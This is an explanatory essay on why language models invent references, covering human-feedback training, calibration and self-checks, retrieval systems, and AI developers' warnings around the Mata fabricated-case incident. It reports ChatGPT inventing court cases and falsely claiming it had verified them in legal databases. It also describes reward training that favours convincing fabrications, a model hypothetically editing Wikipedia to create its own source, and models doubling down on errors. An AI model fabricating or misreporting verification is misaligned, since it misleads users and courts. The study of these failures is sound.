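Before Meta's researchers counted Galactica's invented titles, other laboratories had tried to make language models more truthful by training them on people's ratings, asking them to judge their own answers, and giving them real web pages to work from. None of these early tests counted fabricated references, so the only evidence on whether a remedy would stop a chatbot from inventing court cases was its effect on related errors.

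### Training on human ratings

A model that has only learned to predict text does not always do what a user asks. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

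1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked several answers from the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an automatic procedure adjusted InstructGPT to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained in step 1.

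The scores have a precise meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. The researchers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The truth of an answer therefore affects its score only if it affected what the contractors chose.

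Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, they found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

That is a large improvement, but it applies to tasks that supply a source text, and requests for references are not tasks of this kind. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions from a supplied text made up less than 9% of the customer prompts in the step 2 data. Questions without a source text made up 12.4%, and open-ended writing 45.6%. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often InstructGPT invented facts in these last two categories, except by running a standard test of common misconceptions.

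### When the rater cannot check

A contractor without a source text has to know the answer or research it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in *WebGPT* (2021) that raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip items outside their expertise, so specialised legal questions probably received few ratings. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. They also prioritised helpfulness during training, although they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluation.

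Suppose raters compare two answers to a prompt asking for a court decision on a narrow point. One answer cites an invented case in perfect form, and the other admits that it can't name one. If raters look up the case one time in five, choosing the honest answer whenever they do and the invented case otherwise, the invented case wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model then learns to score it about 1.4 points higher, since ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. The honest answer would score higher only if raters looked up the case more than half the time.

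This example is pessimistic, because some raters would prefer the honest answer without checking. The contractors had instructions to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. But the method works best on errors that raters can see, and a fabricated reference looks just like a real one until somebody searches for it.

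InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts believe" the sock helps the brain out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported the theories, but the experts do not exist. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts had false premises. A request for court decisions that do not exist also has a false premise. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT.

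### TruthfulQA and larger models

The test of misconceptions was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the set of 817 questions mentioned in the survey by Ji and colleagues. Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a false belief. One question asks which relative you may not marry in California, and GPT-3 wrongly answered that you may not marry your first cousin.

An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false statement, so "no comment" passes. The researchers therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the participant's. Part of the gap arose because the participant, unlike the model, could look things up on the internet.

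Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the training text better, including its superstitions. They had deliberately kept 437 questions that the largest GPT-3 did not consistently answer correctly. This biased the test against that model, but the same trend appeared in other model families.

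Larger models do not necessarily invent more references. The bad-luck answer is common in the training text, whereas an invented title usually appears nowhere in it. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer of the errors that come from learning the training text poorly, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A fabricated reference is more like this arithmetic error. In line with that expectation, Meta's team found that smaller versions of Galactica were more prone to hallucinating titles.

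Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvements "small but significant". Both descriptions can be right if GPT-3's score was low. Their finding about declining to answer is more useful for references. When the prompt instructed the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing so. InstructGPT could therefore still decline to answer after training on human ratings, although users had to ask it to.

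### Asking a model whether its answer is true

If a model's own probabilities showed which answers were guesses, a program could hide or flag those answers. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study, Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested three models on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then gave it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They measured the probability that the model assigned to (A), which they called P(True).

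If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.7 are correct. To measure the match, the researchers sorted predictions into ten groups of equal size, from least to most confident, and calculated

E = (1/10) × (|y₁ − x₁| + |y₂ − x₂| + … + |y₁₀ − x₁₀|).

Here x is the average predicted probability in a group and y is the share of that group that was correct. Perfect calibration gives zero.

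The five tests covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words, mathematical word problems and computer code. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing the model several of its own answers to the same question helped further, mostly when the answers were short.

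Without worked examples, calibration was poor and P(True) was usually close to 50%, too uninformative to help a user. People who ask a chatbot about one of its answers don't usually provide such examples. Accuracy and calibration also fell when the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing it. That bias is a problem in a search for precedents, where "none of the above" is often the right answer.

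Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before they tried. They took 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On trivia, the trained model scored 0.864, which is the chance that it gives a higher prediction to a question it can answer than to one it can't. Guessing would score 0.5. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.606 at predicting whether it could fill in missing words, so the skill carried over only partly to new tasks.

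Models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, because the training concentrates probability on the answers that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. However, Kadavath and colleagues warned that some of their methods might not work as well on models trained this way, and that more intensive training might distort calibration beyond repair. ChatGPT did not show users the probabilities or let them change the temperature.

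The study did not test references. It also does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say", so a model could be confident about a widespread mistake. Even so, by July 2022 there was good evidence that large models contain usable information about which of their answers are wrong.

### Asking for the authors three times

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to references. They chose 200 computer science topics and asked each model for five existing titles on each topic, or 1,000 per model. If a Bing search for the exact title found nothing, they counted the title as invented. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

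The share of invented titles was 46.8% for GPT-4, 59.6% for ChatGPT and 73.6% for a late version of GPT-3. Among the open Llama 2 models, it ranged from 66.2% for the largest to 76.7%. Many invented titles combined real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could come from one real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud.

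The researchers then tried to detect made-up titles without searching for them. In the direct method, they asked a model ten times whether a title existed and counted the share of yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked three times who wrote it, each time in a separate session, and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. Their example is "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered "yes" both times it was asked whether this paper existed, but it named Gelles, Moitra and Sahai as the authors in one session and Rao and Yehudayoff in another.

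An open question makes accidental agreement much less likely. Suppose that a model has never met a title and picks one of 20 plausible sets of authors at random. The chance that three sessions give the same set is

20 × (1/20)³ = 1/400.

If the same model answers "yes" to 80% of all questions about whether a title exists, the chance of three yeses is 0.8³, or about 51%. A model can easily repeat a wrong "yes", but it will repeat an author list only if it has memorized the work or if one guess is far more likely than any other.

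Using separate sessions also matters, because in a continuing conversation the model predicts its next words from text that already includes the invented reference, and the likeliest continuation may be to defend it. Kadavath and colleagues note that models typically have no explicit way to tell their own earlier text from text that somebody else supplied. When ChatGPT assured one of the *Mata* lawyers that an invented case was real, it was answering a single leading question, and the answer was not compared with any others.

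Of the single methods, the indirect one worked best for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4, the indirect method and the best direct question did about equally well, scoring 0.878 and 0.887 on the same scale as before. Asking a yes-or-no question repeatedly and counting the answers can therefore help if the model is good enough. Combining the methods worked better than any single method for every model.

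Even a fairly accurate check would miss many fabrications. A score of 0.88 implies that a check could catch roughly 80% of invented titles while wrongly rejecting 20% of real ones. Of GPT-4's 1,000 titles, 468 were invented. About 94 of these would pass such a check, along with 426 real ones, so 18% of the remaining list would still be fabricated. That might be tolerable for a first look at a subject, but not for a court filing.

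Famous authors cause many of the misses. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named as its authors Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and acknowledge that checking a publication index would be more accurate. Their result is more important as evidence of why models fabricate references, since it shows that a model often has enough information to avoid an invented title but writes it anyway.

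### How retrieval works, and WebGPT

In retrieval, a program turns the user's question into a search and adds the pages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. In the product formula for a reference, c then includes those pages as well as the question, and the model is usually much more likely to copy a title from one of them than to invent one.

In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% after they added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt.

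In 2021 OpenAI built its own version, WebGPT, a GPT-3 model that could use a text browser connected to Microsoft's Bing search engine. At each step, the program gave the model the question and the text of the current page, and the model replied with a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When the model quoted a passage, the program saved it with the page's title and web domain, but only if the words appeared on the page. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages. Because the list of references came from those passages, the model could not add an invented page to it, though it could still misread a real one.

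Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. The references made answers easier to compare, since a rater could check each one against the quoted passages instead of researching the subject. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser 56% of the time. They preferred them to the forum's most popular answers 69% of the time, even with WebGPT's references removed. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, compared with 58% and 21% for the best GPT-3 in the original test.

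Raters had trouble spotting hallucinations, so Nakano and colleagues did not count them directly. They believed that WebGPT produced fewer than GPT-3 did, and that most of the remaining ones were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. That seems plausible, given what the summarisation studies had found about models with a source in the prompt.

### Exact quotations in GopherCite and links in LaMDA

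DeepMind took a stricter approach to quotation with GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to write an answer, then the title of a page found through Google, then a quotation from that page. Special symbols marked where the quotation began, and from that point the program let the model write only exact passages from the fetched pages. Without this restriction, about 75% of the quotations were exact after the first round of training.

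The order of writing has a consequence:

P(answer, quotation | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quotation | answer, question, c).

The model writes the answer first and then looks for a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues state that they did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model gave the answer.

Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Human-compiled reference answers to the short questions passed 83.5% of the time. With so few questions, the margins of error are six or seven percentage points.

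GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. By declining about 30% of the questions, it raised its success rate on the rest to about 90% for short questions and 80% for explanations. The operator could choose the threshold, so a legal version could have declined far more often than one for general trivia.

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google chatbot that can look up information. It measures "groundedness", the extent to which a response contains claims that people can check against a known source. Making the model larger improved groundedness but left it far below human performance. Access to a search system offered a way to improve it significantly.

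LaMDA's tools were a calculator, a translator and a search system that returned short facts or web extracts with their URLs. For example, the query "How old is Rafael Nadal?" returned "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35", according to *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023). One part of LaMDA drafted a reply, and another sent queries to the tools until it had enough information to correct the draft. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) says Google trained LaMDA to do this with labelled examples from crowdworkers. Menick and colleagues note that LaMDA showed only a URL as evidence, so users had to find the relevant passage themselves.

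### Real citations that still mislead

The researchers who built these systems did not present them as a complete solution. GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA, where raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful. A version of the underlying model that gave no citations was truthful on 31% of the questions. One of GopherCite's answers was that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with a quotation from an accurate report of the company's slogan. Another was that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

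The task of supporting answers with quotations is partly at fault. Few people have written that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so the model had nothing to quote for the true answer. Menick and colleagues also mention claims that no short quotation can prove, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. "No court has adopted this rule" is a similar claim. The researchers warn that a model may cite one study while ignoring several that failed to replicate it. GopherCite gave the model every page that Google returned, whether or not it was reliable.

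Nakano and colleagues saw a related danger in their training method, which encouraged WebGPT to pick references that raters would find convincing, even ones that misrepresented the evidence as a whole. WebGPT once answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought, because it had used an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely too much on those answers. In legal research, looking up sources could replace invented cases with real ones that do not support the argument. Using codes in place of titles had a similar effect in the Galactica test.

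In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources" for testing whether a source supports a statement. An evaluator first decides whether the statement is clear in its context, since a reply such as "He won it in 1998" can't be understood without the question. The evaluator then decides whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]".

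Under this standard, an invented court case fails because there is no source to read. A real case cited for a rule that the court rejected fails when the evaluator reads the decision. However, a statement that faithfully repeats a false source passes, because the standard covers only attribution and truth is checked separately. The standard is also slow to apply, since somebody has to read the source.

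### Why ChatGPT launched without lookup

By March 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google had described systems that could cite real pages. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested combining their training method with WebGPT's approach. Yet OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November with no way to look anything up. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly explained why, but its earlier papers suggest several possible reasons.

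Cost is probably the strongest reason OpenAI did not build source lookup into its free public chatbot. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to every question and could take up to 100 browsing steps for each, or 6,400 in all. OpenAI had smaller versions that wrote 4 or 16 answers, but even those would have been slow and expensive for a free service. Many requests also needed no sources. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customer prompts in the InstructGPT data.

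Safety may be another reason OpenAI left lookup out of ChatGPT. Nakano and colleagues imagined a model with access to web forms editing Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. They thought WebGPT posed very little risk because it could only search and follow links, but argued that developers should have to provide stronger proof of safety as models became more capable. OpenAI may also have worried that people would rely too much on answers with citations, but this is a less convincing reason to leave lookup out, because ChatGPT could write authoritative-looking citations without it.

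Almost all of WebGPT's training questions came from one Reddit forum, and the model did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question. Nobody had yet shown that it could find the right court decision, and many legal databases require a subscription.

These reasons make the decision understandable, but they apply mainly to full web browsing. A program that only checked whether each cited title existed would have been much simpler. Agrawal and colleagues later paid $75 for 3,000 Bing searches, or 2.5 cents each. Such a check would have flagged many invented titles, though it would also have failed to find real works that are not online and could not have shown whether a source supported the claim.

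### Search tools and newer training in 2025 and 2026

Newer training has reduced false answers partly by making models decline more often, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results showed. It is less clear whether models have improved since GPT-4 at writing references without search, because GPT-4.1 fabricated about as large a share as GPT-4 in separate tests.

Search has made a bigger difference. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCite*, consider the problem of invented papers largely solved in systems that retrieve their sources. They see citations to real papers that don't support the claim as the main remaining problem. Their system chooses only from records in Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, so it cannot cite a nonexistent one. They removed the citations from 200 paragraphs of published papers and asked systems to mark where citations belonged and find the original sources. Their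 system scored 39.2 out of 100, and the best general-purpose model scored 33.1. These scores are low, though they exaggerate the problem because the scoring counts a suitable alternative paper as wrong.

Retrieval helps only if people use it and the reference comes from the retrieved record. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 467 false references from real manuscripts, including references to real works with wrong details. GPTZero's detection software caught 338 of them (72%).

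A model with a search tool may also still write details from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and at least the first author of each real paper, and forced the search tools on. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones. If search had fully made up for gaps in memory, accuracy would have been the same for both groups. Every paper in the test existed, so the results mainly concern errors in references to real papers and do not show how often models with search invent whole works. Newer models have since replaced all three.

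The most effective fix in that study was to take the details from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a program that fetches a paper's official record without using a language model, then had the models correct their entries against it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the results got worse. When the models instead searched and used the database in a single step, 4.8% got worse.

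## Warnings in developers' documents from GPT-2 to GPT-4

ChatGPT launched without a way to look up sources, so its users depended on warnings. Developers had been publishing warnings about false text since 2019, in model cards, research papers and launch announcements. Except for Galactica's model card, which mentioned citations, these documents warned only of false statements in general, so readers had to infer that a model might also invent sources.

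### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, with a model card on GitHub. OpenAI wrote in the card that it did not support uses that require the text to be true, because such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". The sentence still appears on Hugging Face's download page for GPT-2. The exclusion covers legal research, although the card does not mention it.

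But OpenAI was writing for researchers, whom it expected to be the main users. According to Hugging Face, it listed chatbots under entertainment, along with games and "amusing generations".

OpenAI also had evidence that people found the output believable. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about a quarter of the size scored 6.07. OpenAI discussed this result mainly in connection with deliberate misuse. Earlier that year, it had written that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, but it was referring to fake news, impersonation and spam. It did not discuss users who ask a question in good faith and receive an invented source.

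The GPT-3 paper of 2020 had a similar emphasis. Its researchers reported that samples could repeat themselves, lose coherence and contradict themselves. They also found that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They noted that factual errors could give a machine-written article away, because the model had no access to the facts behind the headline. That clue helps only readers who already know the facts. The paper mentions abuse of legal processes only as something a malicious user might attempt.

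OpenAI's model card for GPT-3, written mainly for developers, covers much the same faults and adds that a model trained only on text lacks much context about the world. In *Press Statement*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, conceded that GPT-3 "has a number of limitations".

### InstructGPT, OPT and BLOOM

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it wrote that the models still "make up facts", a plain phrase that suggests invention rather than ordinary error. In the research paper, OpenAI's team advised using the models with great care, or not at all, in high-stakes fields. Their examples included medical diagnosis and law enforcement, but not legal research.

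Meta released OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, to researchers on 3 May 2022 under a non-commercial licence. Its developers warned that false statements could be particularly harmful in fields such as healthcare and scientific discovery, and called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They expected that giving the model retrieved documents would help. Their model card, in an appendix, ruled out production use and mentioned "hallucination" without explaining the term.

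The same appendix contains an example of invented research. Given the heading and opening of a scientific paper's introduction, OPT described a new way of compressing neural networks that removed up to 70% of their parameters. In the caption, the developers comment on which prompts gave the most interesting results but do not mention that the findings are made up. They chose their samples to show both successes and failures, but did not say which this one was.

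BLOOM's model card came closest to a warning for lawyers. BigScience, an open collaboration made up mostly of volunteers, built BLOOM to write in 46 languages and released it in July 2022. In the model card, BigScience (2022) put use in "political and legal domains" out of scope, along with "generating factual content" and any prediction that must be correct. It also warned that BLOOM's output "appears factual but may not be correct". The earlier wording, "is not correct", is preserved in *Adding blurb about mistaking sentience*, an edit by meg, a Hugging Face employee. The change made the warning milder but more accurate, since some of the output was true.

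The restrictions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the card. BigScience named summarising as a task that developers could build on BLOOM, but put "creating reliable summaries" out of scope. It also named question answering, although few people want a question-answering system if they can't use the facts it gives them.

BLOOM's licence gave some of the model card's restrictions legal force. BigScience drew on the card's prohibited uses when it wrote the licence, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The card lists generating content without attributing it to the model as a form of misuse, so a lawyer who filed BLOOM's text as their own work would have misused it even if every case were real. However, the card does not mention invented cases, and few lawyers would visit a page for downloading 329 gigabytes of model data, even though BigScience listed the general public among the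 intended users.

### ChatGPT's launch post and screen

OpenAI listed five limitations in the post that introduced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first was that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI (2022) gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

1. Training on human ratings has no source of truth to check answers against.
2. Training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
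3. Training a model to imitate human answers can mislead it, because the best answer depends on what the model knows rather than on what the human writer knows.

The last reason applies especially well to references. Suppose a trainer who knows a court decision writes out its full citation as an example. This teaches the model to recall what it knows if it has already learned that citation, but otherwise teaches it to produce a full citation without knowing one. OpenAI did not apply this point to citations in the post, and a lawyer could hardly have been expected to make the connection.

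Caution may reduce usefulness less than the post suggests, since the more cautious model in OpenAI's later SimpleQA results got almost as many questions right as the less cautious one.

Other parts of the post were reassuring. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could "admit its mistakes" and "challenge incorrect premises", and illustrated this with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. A reader could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT would also object to a request for court decisions that do not exist. OpenAI also credited human feedback with "substantial reductions" in untruthful output, but it gave no error rate and did not mention that ChatGPT could not check sources.

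Many users never saw the post, but ChatGPT also displayed notices. Screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a supplement to a 2023 paper, show three that appeared in sequence. In the first, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a free research preview that "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and was "not intended to give advice". The second asked users not to share sensitive information, and the third asked for feedback.

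The home screen that followed listed three examples, three capabilities and three limitations. The limitations were occasional incorrect information, occasional harmful or biased content, and limited knowledge of the world after 2021. By May 2023, every page also had a line at the bottom, which Willison (2023) quotes in full in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

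Within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a blunter warning on Twitter. He called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and wrote that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. The Decoder reported that he thought it was great for creative inspiration but not for reliable answers to factual questions. His warning resembled the GPT-2 card's exclusion of uses that need true text, but users did not have to read his tweet before they started using ChatGPT.

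### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in mid-March 2023, after the lawyers in *Mata* filed their brief but before they defended the cases it cited in April. There is little reason to think they saw the card, since it is a 60-page technical document about a newer model than the one behind the free version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses the term "open-domain hallucination" for a confident false statement about the world that is not based on any supplied text, such as an invented court case. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, but the card does not give either model's score.

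To get this improvement, OpenAI had collected ChatGPT answers that users flagged as false and used them in training. By March 2023 the company therefore had a collection of real errors from the public, but it did not publish a breakdown, which might have shown how many involved references.

The card also contains an argument about trust. "Counterintuitively," OpenAI wrote, "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users who get correct answers on subjects they know will trust the model on subjects they don't. They then check less. A simple calculation shows when this outweighs the gain in accuracy:

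errors that get through = error rate × share of answers that nobody checks.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and users check 80% of all answers and catch every error in those. Then 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of all answers are errors that users miss. If a better model is wrong only 10% of the time but users check only 40% of its answers, the figure rises to 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. Halving the error rate lets more errors into finished documents if the share of unchecked answers more than doubles.

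OpenAI did not measure how often people checked GPT-4's answers, so the argument is a prediction, though a plausible one. The card gives two further reasons for it. GPT-4's errors were often harder to spot because they came in an authoritative tone, alongside accurate details. Some of OpenAI's early studies also suggested that cautious phrasing could backfire by leading users to trust a model that seemed careful about its limits.

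OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 tended "to make up facts, to double-down on incorrect information". Of the warnings in these documents, this came closest to describing what happened in *Mata*, where ChatGPT invented cases and then said they were real, but the main text does not mention invented references. OpenAI noted that its policies prohibited using its models for "offering legal or health advice", and it expected GPT-4 to affect jobs in legal services. It urged companies that built on its models to tell users to evaluate the output critically, and called product warnings "essential".

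### Were the users careless or the warnings too vague?

The table summarises the documents and shows where an ordinary user would have found each warning.

| Date | Document | Warning | Mention of references or legal use | Where a user would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2 model card | Model does not tell fact from fiction; no support for uses that need true text | Neither | GitHub |
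| 2020 | GPT-3 paper and model card | Repetition, contradiction, little context about the world | Abuse of legal processes, as deliberate misuse | Research paper, GitHub |
| January–March 2022 | InstructGPT announcement and paper | Models still make up facts | Law enforcement only | OpenAI's website, research paper |
| May 2022 | OPT paper and model card | False statements, hallucination; not for production use | Neither | Research paper |
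| July 2022 | BLOOM model card | Text that appears factual but may be wrong | Legal use out of scope; references not mentioned | Download page |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT launch post | Plausible but incorrect answers | Neither | OpenAI's website |
| From the research preview | ChatGPT's opening notice | Occasional incorrect information | Advice in general | On screen, before the first chat |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 system card | Made-up facts, too much trust from users | Legal advice; no invented references in the main text | 60-page PDF |
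| By May 2023 | Line at the bottom of ChatGPT's page | Inaccurate information about people, places or facts | Neither | Every page |

Some commentators thought the warnings were clear and that careless users had ignored them. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT's weakness "very clear" in the launch post. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quoted the warning on 24 January, five weeks before the lawyers filed their brief, and added that ChatGPT could not distinguish fact from fiction. Above all, a lawyer who has read that the answers may be wrong knows enough to look up a case before citing it, even without understanding how a language model works.

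This argument works well against lawyers, who should read the decisions they cite whatever the notice says, but it is weaker as a defence of the notices. People who learn that a source may contain "incorrect information" will probably expect a wrong date or a misstated rule. A complete citation, with a court, a volume and a page number, looks copied from a record, so its detail seems to be evidence that the case exists.

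In The Verge's *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear*, James Vincent thought the lawyer deserved plenty of blame, but observed that OpenAI's warning would be just as true of Wikipedia, Google or the front page of *The New York Times*. Readers of those sources seldom have to wonder whether a cited work exists. When Vincent asked ChatGPT for ten books on measurement, a subject he knew something about, it made up two of them, and he wrote that he wouldn't have noticed without checking.

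The word "occasionally" was also misleading. Walters and Wilder found that more than half of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, though errors may have been occasional across everything people asked ChatGPT to do, including drafting emails and writing poems. OpenAI's FAQ used the same word, and in early 2023 a writer for Fast Company Middle East said that errors were far more frequent than that in his experience.

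Even the more specific notices did not address fabricated references. The notice about limited knowledge after 2021 suggested that older material was safer, but *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases in *Mata*, supposedly dated from 2019. "It is not intended to give advice" is easy to read as a caution for people without a lawyer. A lawyer looking for precedents wants sources to use in advising a client.

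Willison also objected that the notices did not prepare users for what happened when they questioned an answer. ChatGPT had answered that it had double-checked *Varghese* and that the case could be found on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, though it had access to neither. A user who took the notice seriously and asked ChatGPT to confirm its answer could therefore become more confident in an invented case.

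On balance, OpenAI gave users enough warning that they should not have relied on ChatGPT's answers unchecked, but it did not tell them what the worst errors looked like or how to find them. In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) describe a gap between the risks OpenAI knew about and those it made clear to the average user. They credit OpenAI for the system card but doubt that it helped ordinary users, and they found the on-screen warnings in Google's chatbot Bard even less explicit. They recommend that companies give people warnings they can act on and measure whether the warnings work.

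Willison drafted a warning of that kind to appear beside answers to legal questions. In it he wrote that ChatGPT was "very likely to invent realistic cases that do not actually exist". He acknowledged that a system for showing such warnings would be hard to build, because it might need hundreds of them and probably another language model to decide when to show each one. But the software developer Max Woolf soon built a working prototype. When he asked about "Max v. Woolf", the program displayed the legal warning, and ChatGPT then described a fictitious 2017 plagiarism trial at the High Court in London.

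### From excluded uses to general caution

In its 2019 model card for GPT-2, OpenAI did not support uses that need true text, which put the burden on anyone who wanted to use the model for facts. In its 2022 notices for ChatGPT, OpenAI allowed factual questions, told users that errors were possible, and left them to judge the answers. It used the phrase "make up facts" for InstructGPT in January 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023, but on ChatGPT's screen it wrote of "incorrect" and "inaccurate" information.

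The warning probably became milder mainly because the readers and the products had changed. OpenAI could tell researchers not to use GPT-2 for facts because they were there to study it. A public chatbot would have been much less attractive if OpenAI had warned on its home screen against asking any question that needed a true answer. ChatGPT was also more accurate than GPT-2, which partly justified a milder warning.

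The shift was not complete, since OpenAI's policies still prohibited offering legal advice. But that rule covered who gives advice to whom and did not address whether the cases were real. In April 2023, Willison argued for a return to plain words in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. He conceded that "lie" is not strictly accurate for a program, but thought it more important that people understood the danger.

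### Notices since 2023

Other developers tried putting warnings next to the answers. In July 2023, Willison asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a web page that did not exist. Claude invented a summary, but a notice above it warned that Claude could not visit links and that the response might contain hallucination. A user who knew what "hallucination" meant would have known what to check.

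OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* now lists "fabricated quotes, studies, citations or references to non-existent sources" among the errors ChatGPT can make. OpenAI tells users there to verify references and, when accuracy matters, to open the links themselves. The 2022 notices lacked this explicit warning, though users have to visit the help site to read it. OpenAI's general user guide, *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026), still introduces the problem by noting that models "may sometimes produce incorrect information".

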